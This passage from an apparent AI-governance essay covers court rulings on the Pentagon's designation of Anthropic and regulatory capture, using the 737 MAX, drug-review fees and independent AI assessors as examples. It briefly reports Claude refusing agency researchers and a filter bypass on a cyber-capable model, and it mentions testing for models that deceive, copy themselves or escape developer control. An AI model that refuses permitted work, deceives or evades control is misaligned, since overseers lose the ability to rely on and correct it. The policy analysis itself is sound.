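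The majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because the case involved national security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department's evidence included an instance of Claude refusing to answer researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during fighting.

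That fear is partly reasonable, because an army needs to know that its tools will work. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The Pentagon also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. That is hard to reconcile with urgent worries about Claude's reliability, unless the military had no replacement ready.

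Anthropic could win one case and lose the other because the two laws are worded differently. That difference doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about motive, since Hegseth made both determinations on the same day and over the same dispute. Court review is therefore better than no safeguard, but a court that defers heavily to the government may accept an explanation that another court would reject.

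The department had also skipped the notice and chance to reply that the second law requires, and the majority called this a harmless error. Anyone checking for political loyalty should take such an omission more seriously than the majority did. Officials who give notice have to commit to a reason before they act, which makes it harder to find a better one afterwards.

#### Where the lawsuits stand

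The California ruling permanently enjoins the first designation, but the second remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the request undecided, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

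Set side by side, the three American decisions do poorly on most of the questions:

| | Fable 5 order | GPT-5.6 request | Supply-chain designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reason | None in detail | None in detail | Yes, tested in court |
| Standard fixed beforehand | No public standard | No public standard | Two laws, but courts dispute the meaning of one |
| Rivals treated alike | Partly: OpenAI also faced limits, but milder ones | Partly | Unusual for an American company |
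| Official could refuse the president and keep the post | No | No | No |
| Court review | Very limited | No order to challenge | Yes, with conflicting findings |

### Security or politics

Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 supports reading the Fable 5 order as a security decision. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the same model behind filters, and a credible partner with money invested in Anthropic had just got past one of them. On that Friday afternoon, officials could not know how much further the technique would go. If they waited, criminals might use the model over the weekend for attacks that nobody could undo.

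Officials' later actions also fit this explanation. They first let trusted organisations back in, then lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had repaired the filter. They restrained OpenAI too. They also lifted the controls without settling the Pentagon's dispute. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's account of a CNBC interview, quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still complaining in November that Anthropic barred the uses he wanted. If the order was meant to force the company to drop its terms, officials lifted it even though it had failed to do so.

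The case that the decision was political starts with its timing. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic for months, and earlier in June Hegseth had rejected the company's petition to change its designation (Fortune, 2026). Days later, another department used an export law in an unprecedented way, at the end of a working week, with immediate effect and no written explanation. If Anthropic's tests are right, other companies' models could do what had alarmed the government, yet officials did not publicly order any of those models off the market. The order applied to foreigners, although a bypass is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. Judge Lin later found that the administration had already retaliated against Anthropic once.

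The government could punish Anthropic without getting a concession from it. Losing its best products for almost three weeks would hurt the company and warn others, even if its terms for the military stayed the same.

A third possibility is disorganisation. Less than a week after the order, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the administration's AI team as forming "on the fly". Senior adviser David Sacks was stepping back, and another, Sriram Krishnan, was preparing to leave. Without an agreed procedure, officials might have used the strongest legal tool available and then spent two weeks working out what they wanted in return for withdrawing it.

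The public evidence best fits a real warning that officials handled badly. Amazon's report makes it unlikely that officials invented the concern, but it can't show whether they would have given more time to a company they liked. An official may also be sincerely worried about a model and find it easier to act because the White House dislikes its maker.

Some evidence would help to separate the explanations:

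- The technical assessment and its date. If government testers recommended a suspension before political appointees decided on one, the security explanation gains a lot. If officials asked for the assessment only after they had drafted the order, the political one does.
- Tests of other models. Officials who were worried about the bypass should have tried it, or something like it, on OpenAI's and Google's models as well.
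- The alternatives they considered. An internal note explaining why a 48-hour deadline for a repair would not do would support the security explanation.
- The drafts of the settlement. Any request about military terms, public criticism or political donations would have nothing to do with the filter.
- The list of people who knew in advance. Hegseth's office had a legitimate interest in a cyber threat, but messages from it about teaching Anthropic a lesson would be damning.

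The government holds nearly all of this evidence, and it could show the classified parts to an inspector general or a congressional committee without publishing them. The political explanation of the Fable 5 order would also become much more likely if a company on good terms with the White House later released a model with a comparable flaw and received only a private phone call.

### Who answers to whom in the Super Intelligence Force

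On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. The Force can't approve or block a release itself, but its recommendations may determine which checks the government applies to the next disputed model.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs: Michael of the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members, while Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

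Every government member of the Force except Vance, whom voters elected, owes his post to the president. The published arrangements don't give the Force a member from the other party or require it to report to Congress or the public. If the Force concluded that the order against Anthropic had been a mistake, it would have to tell the people responsible for the order.

The Force also includes two people directly involved in a dispute with a developer. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Michael was asked on CNBC in November, while his department was fighting Anthropic in court, whether he still considered the company a risk, and he answered "definitely". Both may sincerely believe Anthropic is a risk, but a judge in their position would have to step aside. The Force could adopt the same rule and have members leave the room when it discusses a company that their department is suing,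 buying from or excluding.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. That period ends on 1 February 2027, counted from the announcement. A short term limits how much power the group can gather, but it also leaves no one responsible for following up on its advice. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

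In the meantime, Clayton has begun dealing with developers. He wants a process for reporting incidents, which the Force may recommend making compulsory. Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests, and Clayton says "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations repair their systems (MeriTalk, 2026). The instruction was sensible, but MeriTalk mentions no law authorising it, and a company with other business before the government might find a less sensible instruction just as hard to refuse.

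The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which serves as its main point of contact with Clayton's group. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's leaders can ask prosecutors to notify them before seeking to open AI investigations or bringing charges. This can stop two offices from pursuing the same case, but it also lets senior appointees learn about an investigation of a developer before it starts. A written record of contacts between the two groups about individual companies would help a later inspector see whether anyone on the Force had tried to start or stop a case.

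### Protecting regulators from removal after Trump v. Slaughter

Ferguson is the only member of the Force whose government post Congress had tried to shield from the president. The law that created the FTC in 1914 lets a president remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that presidents could remove commissioners only for those reasons, and Congress copied the arrangement for many other agencies.

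In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without citing any of the listed grounds for removal. He told her that keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. She sued. That September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, with three justices dissenting. It also agreed to consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

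The case means Congress can't rely on a for-cause clause to protect the head of a new AI agency. Blocking a product is an exercise of executive power, and the argument against *Humphrey's Executor* is that the Constitution gives all such power to an elected president, who must be able to control the people who use it on his behalf. The argument is serious because voters can punish a president, but not a commissioner, for a bad decision. It is weakest when the president wants a regulator to ignore evidence to help a friend or hurt a critic, because voters may never find out.

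The court indicated in May 2025 that the Federal Reserve might be an exception because of its unusual structure and history. An agency that reviews AI models would be more like the FTC. Purely advisory bodies may have a better claim to protection, since they exercise little executive power, but a drafter should check the court's reasoning before relying on that.

Other protections work even if the president dismisses the agency's head. Suppose government testers find that Larkmoor's new model is safe, but the president is angry with Larkmoor and tells the agency's head to block it. She refuses, he dismisses her, and her successor signs the order the next day. Without further legal protections, the block stands. But if the law requires the agency to publish the testers' conclusion before anyone decides and, within 14 days, to persuade a judge whom the president can't replace, the successor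 must explain in court why she is overruling her own experts.

Congress could also require the president to put in writing any instruction about a particular model and send a copy to both parties' leaders on a congressional committee. He would still control the agency but could no longer hide how he used it. States can still protect their regulators under their own constitutions, since *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns only the federal executive.

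### China: party loyalty as part of the test

Someone may notice if an American official favours the president's party, because that requires departing from the stated standard, but a Chinese official can serve the Communist Party by applying the standard correctly.

The current national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It largely carries over a technical document from 2024, which lists 31 risks in five categories. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum for each risk:

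| Category | Risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccuracy in specialised services, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 |

The political category includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the country's image and threats to national unity. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many other governments restrict.

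The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300. A third bank, also of at least 500, holds questions the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and national heroes. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of 300 from this bank. A provider therefore can't pass with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether, because the model must give acceptable answers about the political system.

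This standard does well on two of the five questions because officials published it beforehand and can apply the same numbers to every company. Political loyalty enters through what the test measures, so anyone checking a government's standard also has to examine how each part of the test relates to the harm it is supposed to prevent.

Very little of this test relates to catastrophe. A provider might include a question about explosives under terrorism, but the test would only show whether the answer was acceptable. It would not show how much the model could help a skilled attacker, whether it could break into a power company's network, or whether it would escape its developer's control. The 2024 document urged providers to pay attention to models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no questions or pass rate for any of these. China's AI Safety Governance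 Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses similar dangers in more detail but does not require testing for them before launch either.

The pass rate is also a problem. A limit of 100 bad answers in 1,000 makes sense for offensive remarks, which each do limited harm, but not for instructions that could kill thousands of people if a single correct answer reached the wrong person.

A chatbot submitted in Shanghai could pass the standard's content tests even if it could guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus. It would pass, for example, if it gave acceptable answers to 985 of 1,000 questions and passed the refusal tests. A chatbot with no dangerous skills would fail if it answered 120 of the 1,000 questions with frank criticism of the party.

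## Keeping a regulator from depending on the companies it regulates

An agency that the president can't punish can still come to favour developers, even if no one offers a bribe. Suppose eight government engineers have 30 days to review Larkmoor's new model. They can't build their own tests in that time, so they rerun Larkmoor's. The two who best understand the results used to work there, and one of them hopes to go back. Larkmoor's fees pay part of the agency's costs, and the company has just donated to the legislator who sets the rest of its budget. The engineers may be right to approve the model, but this dependence on Larkmoor makes approval easier than refusal.

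### Capture, and what would prove it

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. A handful of companies each have a lot at stake in a rule, so they have reason to organise, while millions of consumers each lose a little and mostly don't notice. According to ProMarket (2021), an organised industry can lobby politicians, finance their campaigns and employ them after they leave office.

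Economists came to call a regulator's drift towards serving the companies it regulates "regulatory capture". The idea is easy to apply too widely. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote a letter advising a railroad president to leave the new railroad commission alone. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, shows only what one lawyer with an interest in the matter expected the commission to do.

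Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to explain a good part of the shift.

They also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no agency or a new one. They suspect weak capture is common. Signs that developers influence an AI agency are therefore usually a reason to repair it and rarely to abolish it.

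An American decision shows how hard it is to establish that a regulator has been captured. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the Commerce Department's testing centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Capture is a possible explanation, because publication plausibly served the public and developers may prefer silence about their models' flaws. However, no public evidence shows that a developer asked for the change, and officials may have had their own reasons for secrecy.

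The third requirement also means that an agency doesn't count as captured if it misses a danger because it has too few staff, unless the industry helped keep it understaffed. The dangerous model gets through whether the agency is captured or understaffed, but more money would fix only the understaffing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs in the United States, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. From 2009 it let Boeing run an internal unit that did much of the checking. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit. Some were "authorized representatives", who had to act for the FAA while Boeing paid and managed them. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised the unit. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification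 plans to the unit, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly, and 346 people died in two crashes.

#### What the FAA did not know

Several facts about MCAS never reached the FAA officials who needed them:

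- It was an important new function. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed not to talk about MCAS outside the company, as CBS News reported. Attention to it might have led the FAA to require simulator training for pilots, which could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone.
- Pilots might react too slowly. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed four seconds.
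- It had become more powerful. Boeing's early safety analysis had MCAS moving the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests in 2016, but the analysis it had given the FAA still showed the lower figure, as Dominic Gates reported in the Seattle Times in 2019.
- One of the people acting for the FAA had doubts. This representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about repeated activation, but did not pass them on to the agency, according to Business Jet Traveler.

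The representatives had reason to hesitate. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report on the 737 Max, which blamed Boeing for a "culture of concealment" and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* recounts that the staff also found FAA managers had sided with Boeing after the agency's own specialists recommended otherwise.

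Much of this was deception, which is a different problem from capture. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. The managers' decisions to overrule their specialists are closer to capture, as is an October 2018 law that made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work. Natalie Kitroeff and David Gelles reported in the New York Times in 2019 that Boeing had lobbied for the law. It came too late to explain the approval of the MAX, but such deliberate lobbying fits Carpenter and Moss's third requirement.

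#### What changed afterwards

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each representative individually and set civil penalties for supervisors who interfere with them. Manufacturers must now disclose systems that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's input. Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not have replaced Boeing's 1,500 people.

In 2019 the FAA had also taken over the final inspection and certification of each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for each new 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and the FAA capped production. In 2025 it nevertheless renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it let Boeing certify some new aircraft again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

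A regulator that reads a developer's safety case could repeat the FAA's mistake if the safety case is out of date. If Larkmoor tests a model in August and retrains it in September, the August results may describe a weaker model than the one customers will get. The regulator should require the developer to report every change made since the tests, and should repeat a few tests that it chooses itself on the final version.

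### Whether the AI agencies can do their own checking

No AI agency has delegated approvals as formally as the FAA did, but a small agency may still have to rely on the developer's work.

| | US testing centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU unit for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year from Congress | About eight times the US centre's | Part of the European Commission's budget |
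| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Over 100 technical staff | 35 to 38 |
| Access to models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Can demand it |

The appropriation for CAISI, the American centre, has not risen in three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government loan brings this year's total to about $15 million. Representative Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million a year, but the bill he sponsored provides $20 million.

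Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Because the companies wrote them, these documents are an imperfect record of who found what, but the difference is consistent with the two bodies' budgets.

The EU has the strongest powers but few people to use them. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports 38 people joining the AI Office to monitor companies. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counts 36 in the evaluation unit, which is probably the same team. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that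 fixed EU salaries make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff, and that the job probably needs more than 150 people. By that estimate, the unit has about a quarter of the staff it needs.

On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Asking for documents is a sensible start for a small team, but developers write most of the material they send back. Unless the EU also uses its power to test models itself, it could end up in the same position as the FAA in 2016.

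Computing power can create the same dependence. In October the British government announced £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory, plus up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The laboratory will look for biological threats and won't judge model releases. But ministers who later wanted to confront either company would know that it supplied one of their flagship projects. The government gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million of public money, which leaves the institute less dependent on the companies.

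### What fees do to a regulator

Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency doesn't directly lose money by refusing one. The industry gets its influence when the fee programme is renewed. Congress must renew it every five years, and the FDA first negotiates the terms with the companies. The current programme ends in September 2027.

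Other regulators depend on fees even more. Maryanne Demasi found in *From FDA to MHRA* (2022) that industry fees supplied 65 per cent of the FDA's funding for drug review, 86 per cent of the British regulator's budget and 96 per cent of the Australian regulator's.

Defenders of the fees say they pay for more reviewers, so patients get useful drugs sooner. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.5 per cent of the drugs approved in the eight years after fees began, compared with 3.1 per cent of those approved in the eight years before. Withdrawals are so rare that a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

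Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated how much sooner drugs reached patients because of the fee programme, and put the benefit at 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm at 56,000 years of life at most, counting all the damage done by drugs that companies submitted under the programme and later withdrew. This is a strong argument for the programme, although it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Because the fees also came with review deadlines, neither study can separate the effect of industry funding from the effect of the deadlines.

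The calculation would be different for frontier AI. Drug regulators can usually stop sales after the first injuries, but no agency can recall published model weights. An AI regulator would also have far fewer companies paying its fees. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, at one point got 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue from Washington Mutual. Its examiners found serious problems with the bank's lending, but the agency did little to make the bank fix them before it collapsed in 2008. If four developers shared the cost of an AI regulator equally, each would supply 25 per cent.

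None of the three AI agencies charges developers for reviews. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, however, Rajeev Gupta of the insurance company Cowbell suggests a public-private body that would have regulatory authority and be funded by the developers.

### Officials who move to industry

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced 55 FDA medical reviewers who had assessed cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. Bien and Prasad did not test whether those 15 had been more lenient.

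In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. Each examiner makes many decisions alone, so favouritism is easier to detect there than it would be in a few big AI reviews.

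Hopes of a new job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 cases of false accounting. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally been tougher, perhaps because winning cases showed their skill. But there was some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington. An AI tester could likewise impress a future employer by finding a flaw that others had missed. The official who decides whether the flaw should stop the launch has less of this incentive.

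Governments can hardly avoid hiring from developers. The AI Security Institute advertises that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, once led OpenAI's alignment work and now heads AI safety at the American centre. These people know where developers' tests are weak, and an agency without them would have to rely more on the companies' own claims.

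Officials can also lose the government's support because of where they used to work. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was removed after only days as director of the American centre. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

### Political pressure on the agency's masters

Companies don't need to influence testers if they can influence the people who decide how to use the test results. The American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline in June. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence, while a group that included David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders competed to influence the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the White House planned in October to bring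 over three of the centre's senior officials. A developer's complaint about their findings might then reach the president sooner.

According to the Associated Press, Sacks, a venture capitalist, now sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, which is writing a report for the president on AI risks. People who have built and financed technology companies know things that officials don't. A council could use that knowledge without giving investors a say in its conclusions by taking their evidence in public and leaving the drafting to members with no stake.

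Developers and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees funded largely by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. By February 2026 Meta had committed $65 million to state races, and Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards. Anthropic opposed the other donors, but a legislator elected with help from either side may be indebted to a developer.

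Some lobbying, such as OpenAI's request for more money for the American centre, strengthens the testers. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, notes that techUK had asked for more funding for the AI Security Institute. One possible motive, which Olney would have understood, is that an agency that can test models but not block their release reassures the public while placing little burden on the companies. The companies may also want good tests. Their response to a bill that let the same agency block a release would show more about their motives.

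### Remedies and their costs

An agency needs enough engineers and computing power to test the final version of a model without the developer's help. Obernolte's $100 million a year roughly indicates the cost in the United States. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff in Europe by 2030. Governments would also have to pay AI specialists more than other officials of the same rank, which their colleagues will resent. Short tours of duty, which the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios favours, make recruitment easier but send more people back to industry.

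A cooling-off period stops officials from joining a company they have recently reviewed. US law already restricts former officials from lobbying their old agency, but generally lets them work for a regulated company if they don't contact the agency on its behalf. A stricter ban could deter good candidates, so the government should pay people while they wait. If 20 reviewers earning $200,000 leave each year, paying them all for a year would cost $4 million. The ban should cover companies whose models they reviewed, but let them work for universities and other agencies.

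Fees are less of a threat to a regulator's independence if the legislature sets them as a levy. The legislature could charge developers according to the computing power they use for training, have the tax authority collect the money, and fix the agency's budget for five years. Developers could not then threaten to withhold payment or bargain over the next renewal with the officials reviewing their models. The treasury would have to cover the shortfall if a large developer failed or moved abroad, and developers would still lobby the legislature over the rate.

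A second agency can check the first. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes recommendations, but it neither approves aircraft nor answers to the FAA. In September 2019 it criticised the assumptions about pilots' reactions behind the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of the planes had already crashed. A second agency for AI should therefore repeat a random sample of the first agency's reviews before the models are released. If the first agency spends $2 million on each of 20 reviews a year, repeating four of them costs another $8 million and delays those four launches. The second agency should get its budget from a different committee of the legislature, so that a developer can't weaken both agencies by winning over the same few politicians.

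## Hiring outside assessors who can report against the developer

A developer can hire an outside assessor within weeks, while creating a second agency would require a law and a budget. The assessor may also be better at testing models than either agency's staff. But the developer normally drafts the contract, and a few ordinary terms can keep a bad result from reaching the public.

Suppose Larkmoor chooses a firm and pays it $600,000 to check the safeguards on its next AI model. Larkmoor gives the firm three weeks with an early version of the model, lets it speak to two named engineers, and keeps the right to approve the report. The firm also earns $4 million a year installing Larkmoor's products for banks. If it writes a harsh report, Larkmoor can refuse to publish it, hire someone else next time, and end the installation work. The firm can avoid this without lying, by deciding that a worrying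 result needs more study before it goes into the report.

### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on such contracts comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The auditor measured the factory's pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator, which could punish violations.

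Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they divided 473 factories at random into two groups. For two years, one group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers changed the auditors' terms:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
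2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. They sent engineers from technical colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings soon after the auditor's visit. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings came close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from chimneys, while back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new terms were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of terms and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

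The factories with the new audits then polluted about 0.21 standard deviations less across all the pollutants measured. (A standard deviation measures how widely factories differ from one another.) The worst polluters made most of the reduction. This makes sense because the regulator kept its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so those factories now had reason to fear an accurate reading.

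The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Copying only the random assignment may not produce the whole effect.

### What an AI fund could copy

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord paid $5 million a year into a fund, the fund would have $30 million a year for assessments, and no company could save money by dismissing a critic. People outside the companies would have to run the fund.

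Random assignment is harder because few organisations can test a frontier model well. The fund could keep separate lists for biology, cyberattacks and models that disobey their developers, with three or four approved assessors on each, and pick one at random for each review. A developer would often get the same assessors, but it couldn't choose a friendly one or try several until one approved.

To check an assessor's results, a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same saved version of the model. If the assessor softened 10 results, the second team would have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one of those tests.

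A disagreement between two teams would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than it was in Gujarat. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but a skilled tester may find dangerous behaviour in a model that a weaker tester thinks harmless. Someone would have to read both teams' logs before accusing anyone of dishonesty. The fund also should not copy Gujarat's bonus for accuracy, because an assessor who earns more by agreeing with a second team has little reason to look for a danger that the second team might miss.

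The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish factories. Better audits of AI models would give the public more honest reports, but those reports would change releases only if someone with authority acted on them.

### Who chooses and pays today

Developers still choose their own assessors. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters in October 2026 that this gives developers leverage over what assessors report, because assessors know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

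Anthropic's trust could choose some of the outside reviewers itself by using its power to request outside reviews. Reviewers the trustees chose would be less beholden to management. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not yet used this power when Anthropic published its August report, and urges the trust to use it next time.

METR, a nonprofit that both Anthropic and OpenAI use, avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment for risk assessments. Donations fund it, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. According to its website, it does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies sell model use. A developer can still stop inviting METR to assess its models.

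Concern that developers might stop inviting outside assessors affected a report on the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they noticed gaps in the data, the investigation grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. Reuters reported that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped some of their judgement calls. The risk had this effect without OpenAI needing to threaten them. Readers can discount the report a little only because the two groups disclosed the concern.

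#### Shares and other business

Anthropic says an evaluator should have no stake in the developer and no financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR comes close to meeting this standard. Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic announced in September as its first embedded evaluator, is further from meeting it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will do the evaluations and may do them honestly, but a damning report on Claude could hurt Accenture's wider business.

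Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies what happens inside a model as it works. According to thezvi, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor whose owners might sell to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A contract could rule out such a sale for a year or two after the assessment.

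Apollo Research bars any employee with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. This rule covers personal shareholdings but not the organisation's own need for paid work. A contract should therefore cover both, and the assessor should publish how much the developer pays it for anything other than the assessment.

### What assessors can see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which makes their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so a developer can claim to comply while showing evaluators very little.

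In September the two largest American developers promised to accept embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic on 12 September, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies have since published terms.

#### Anthropic's three tiers

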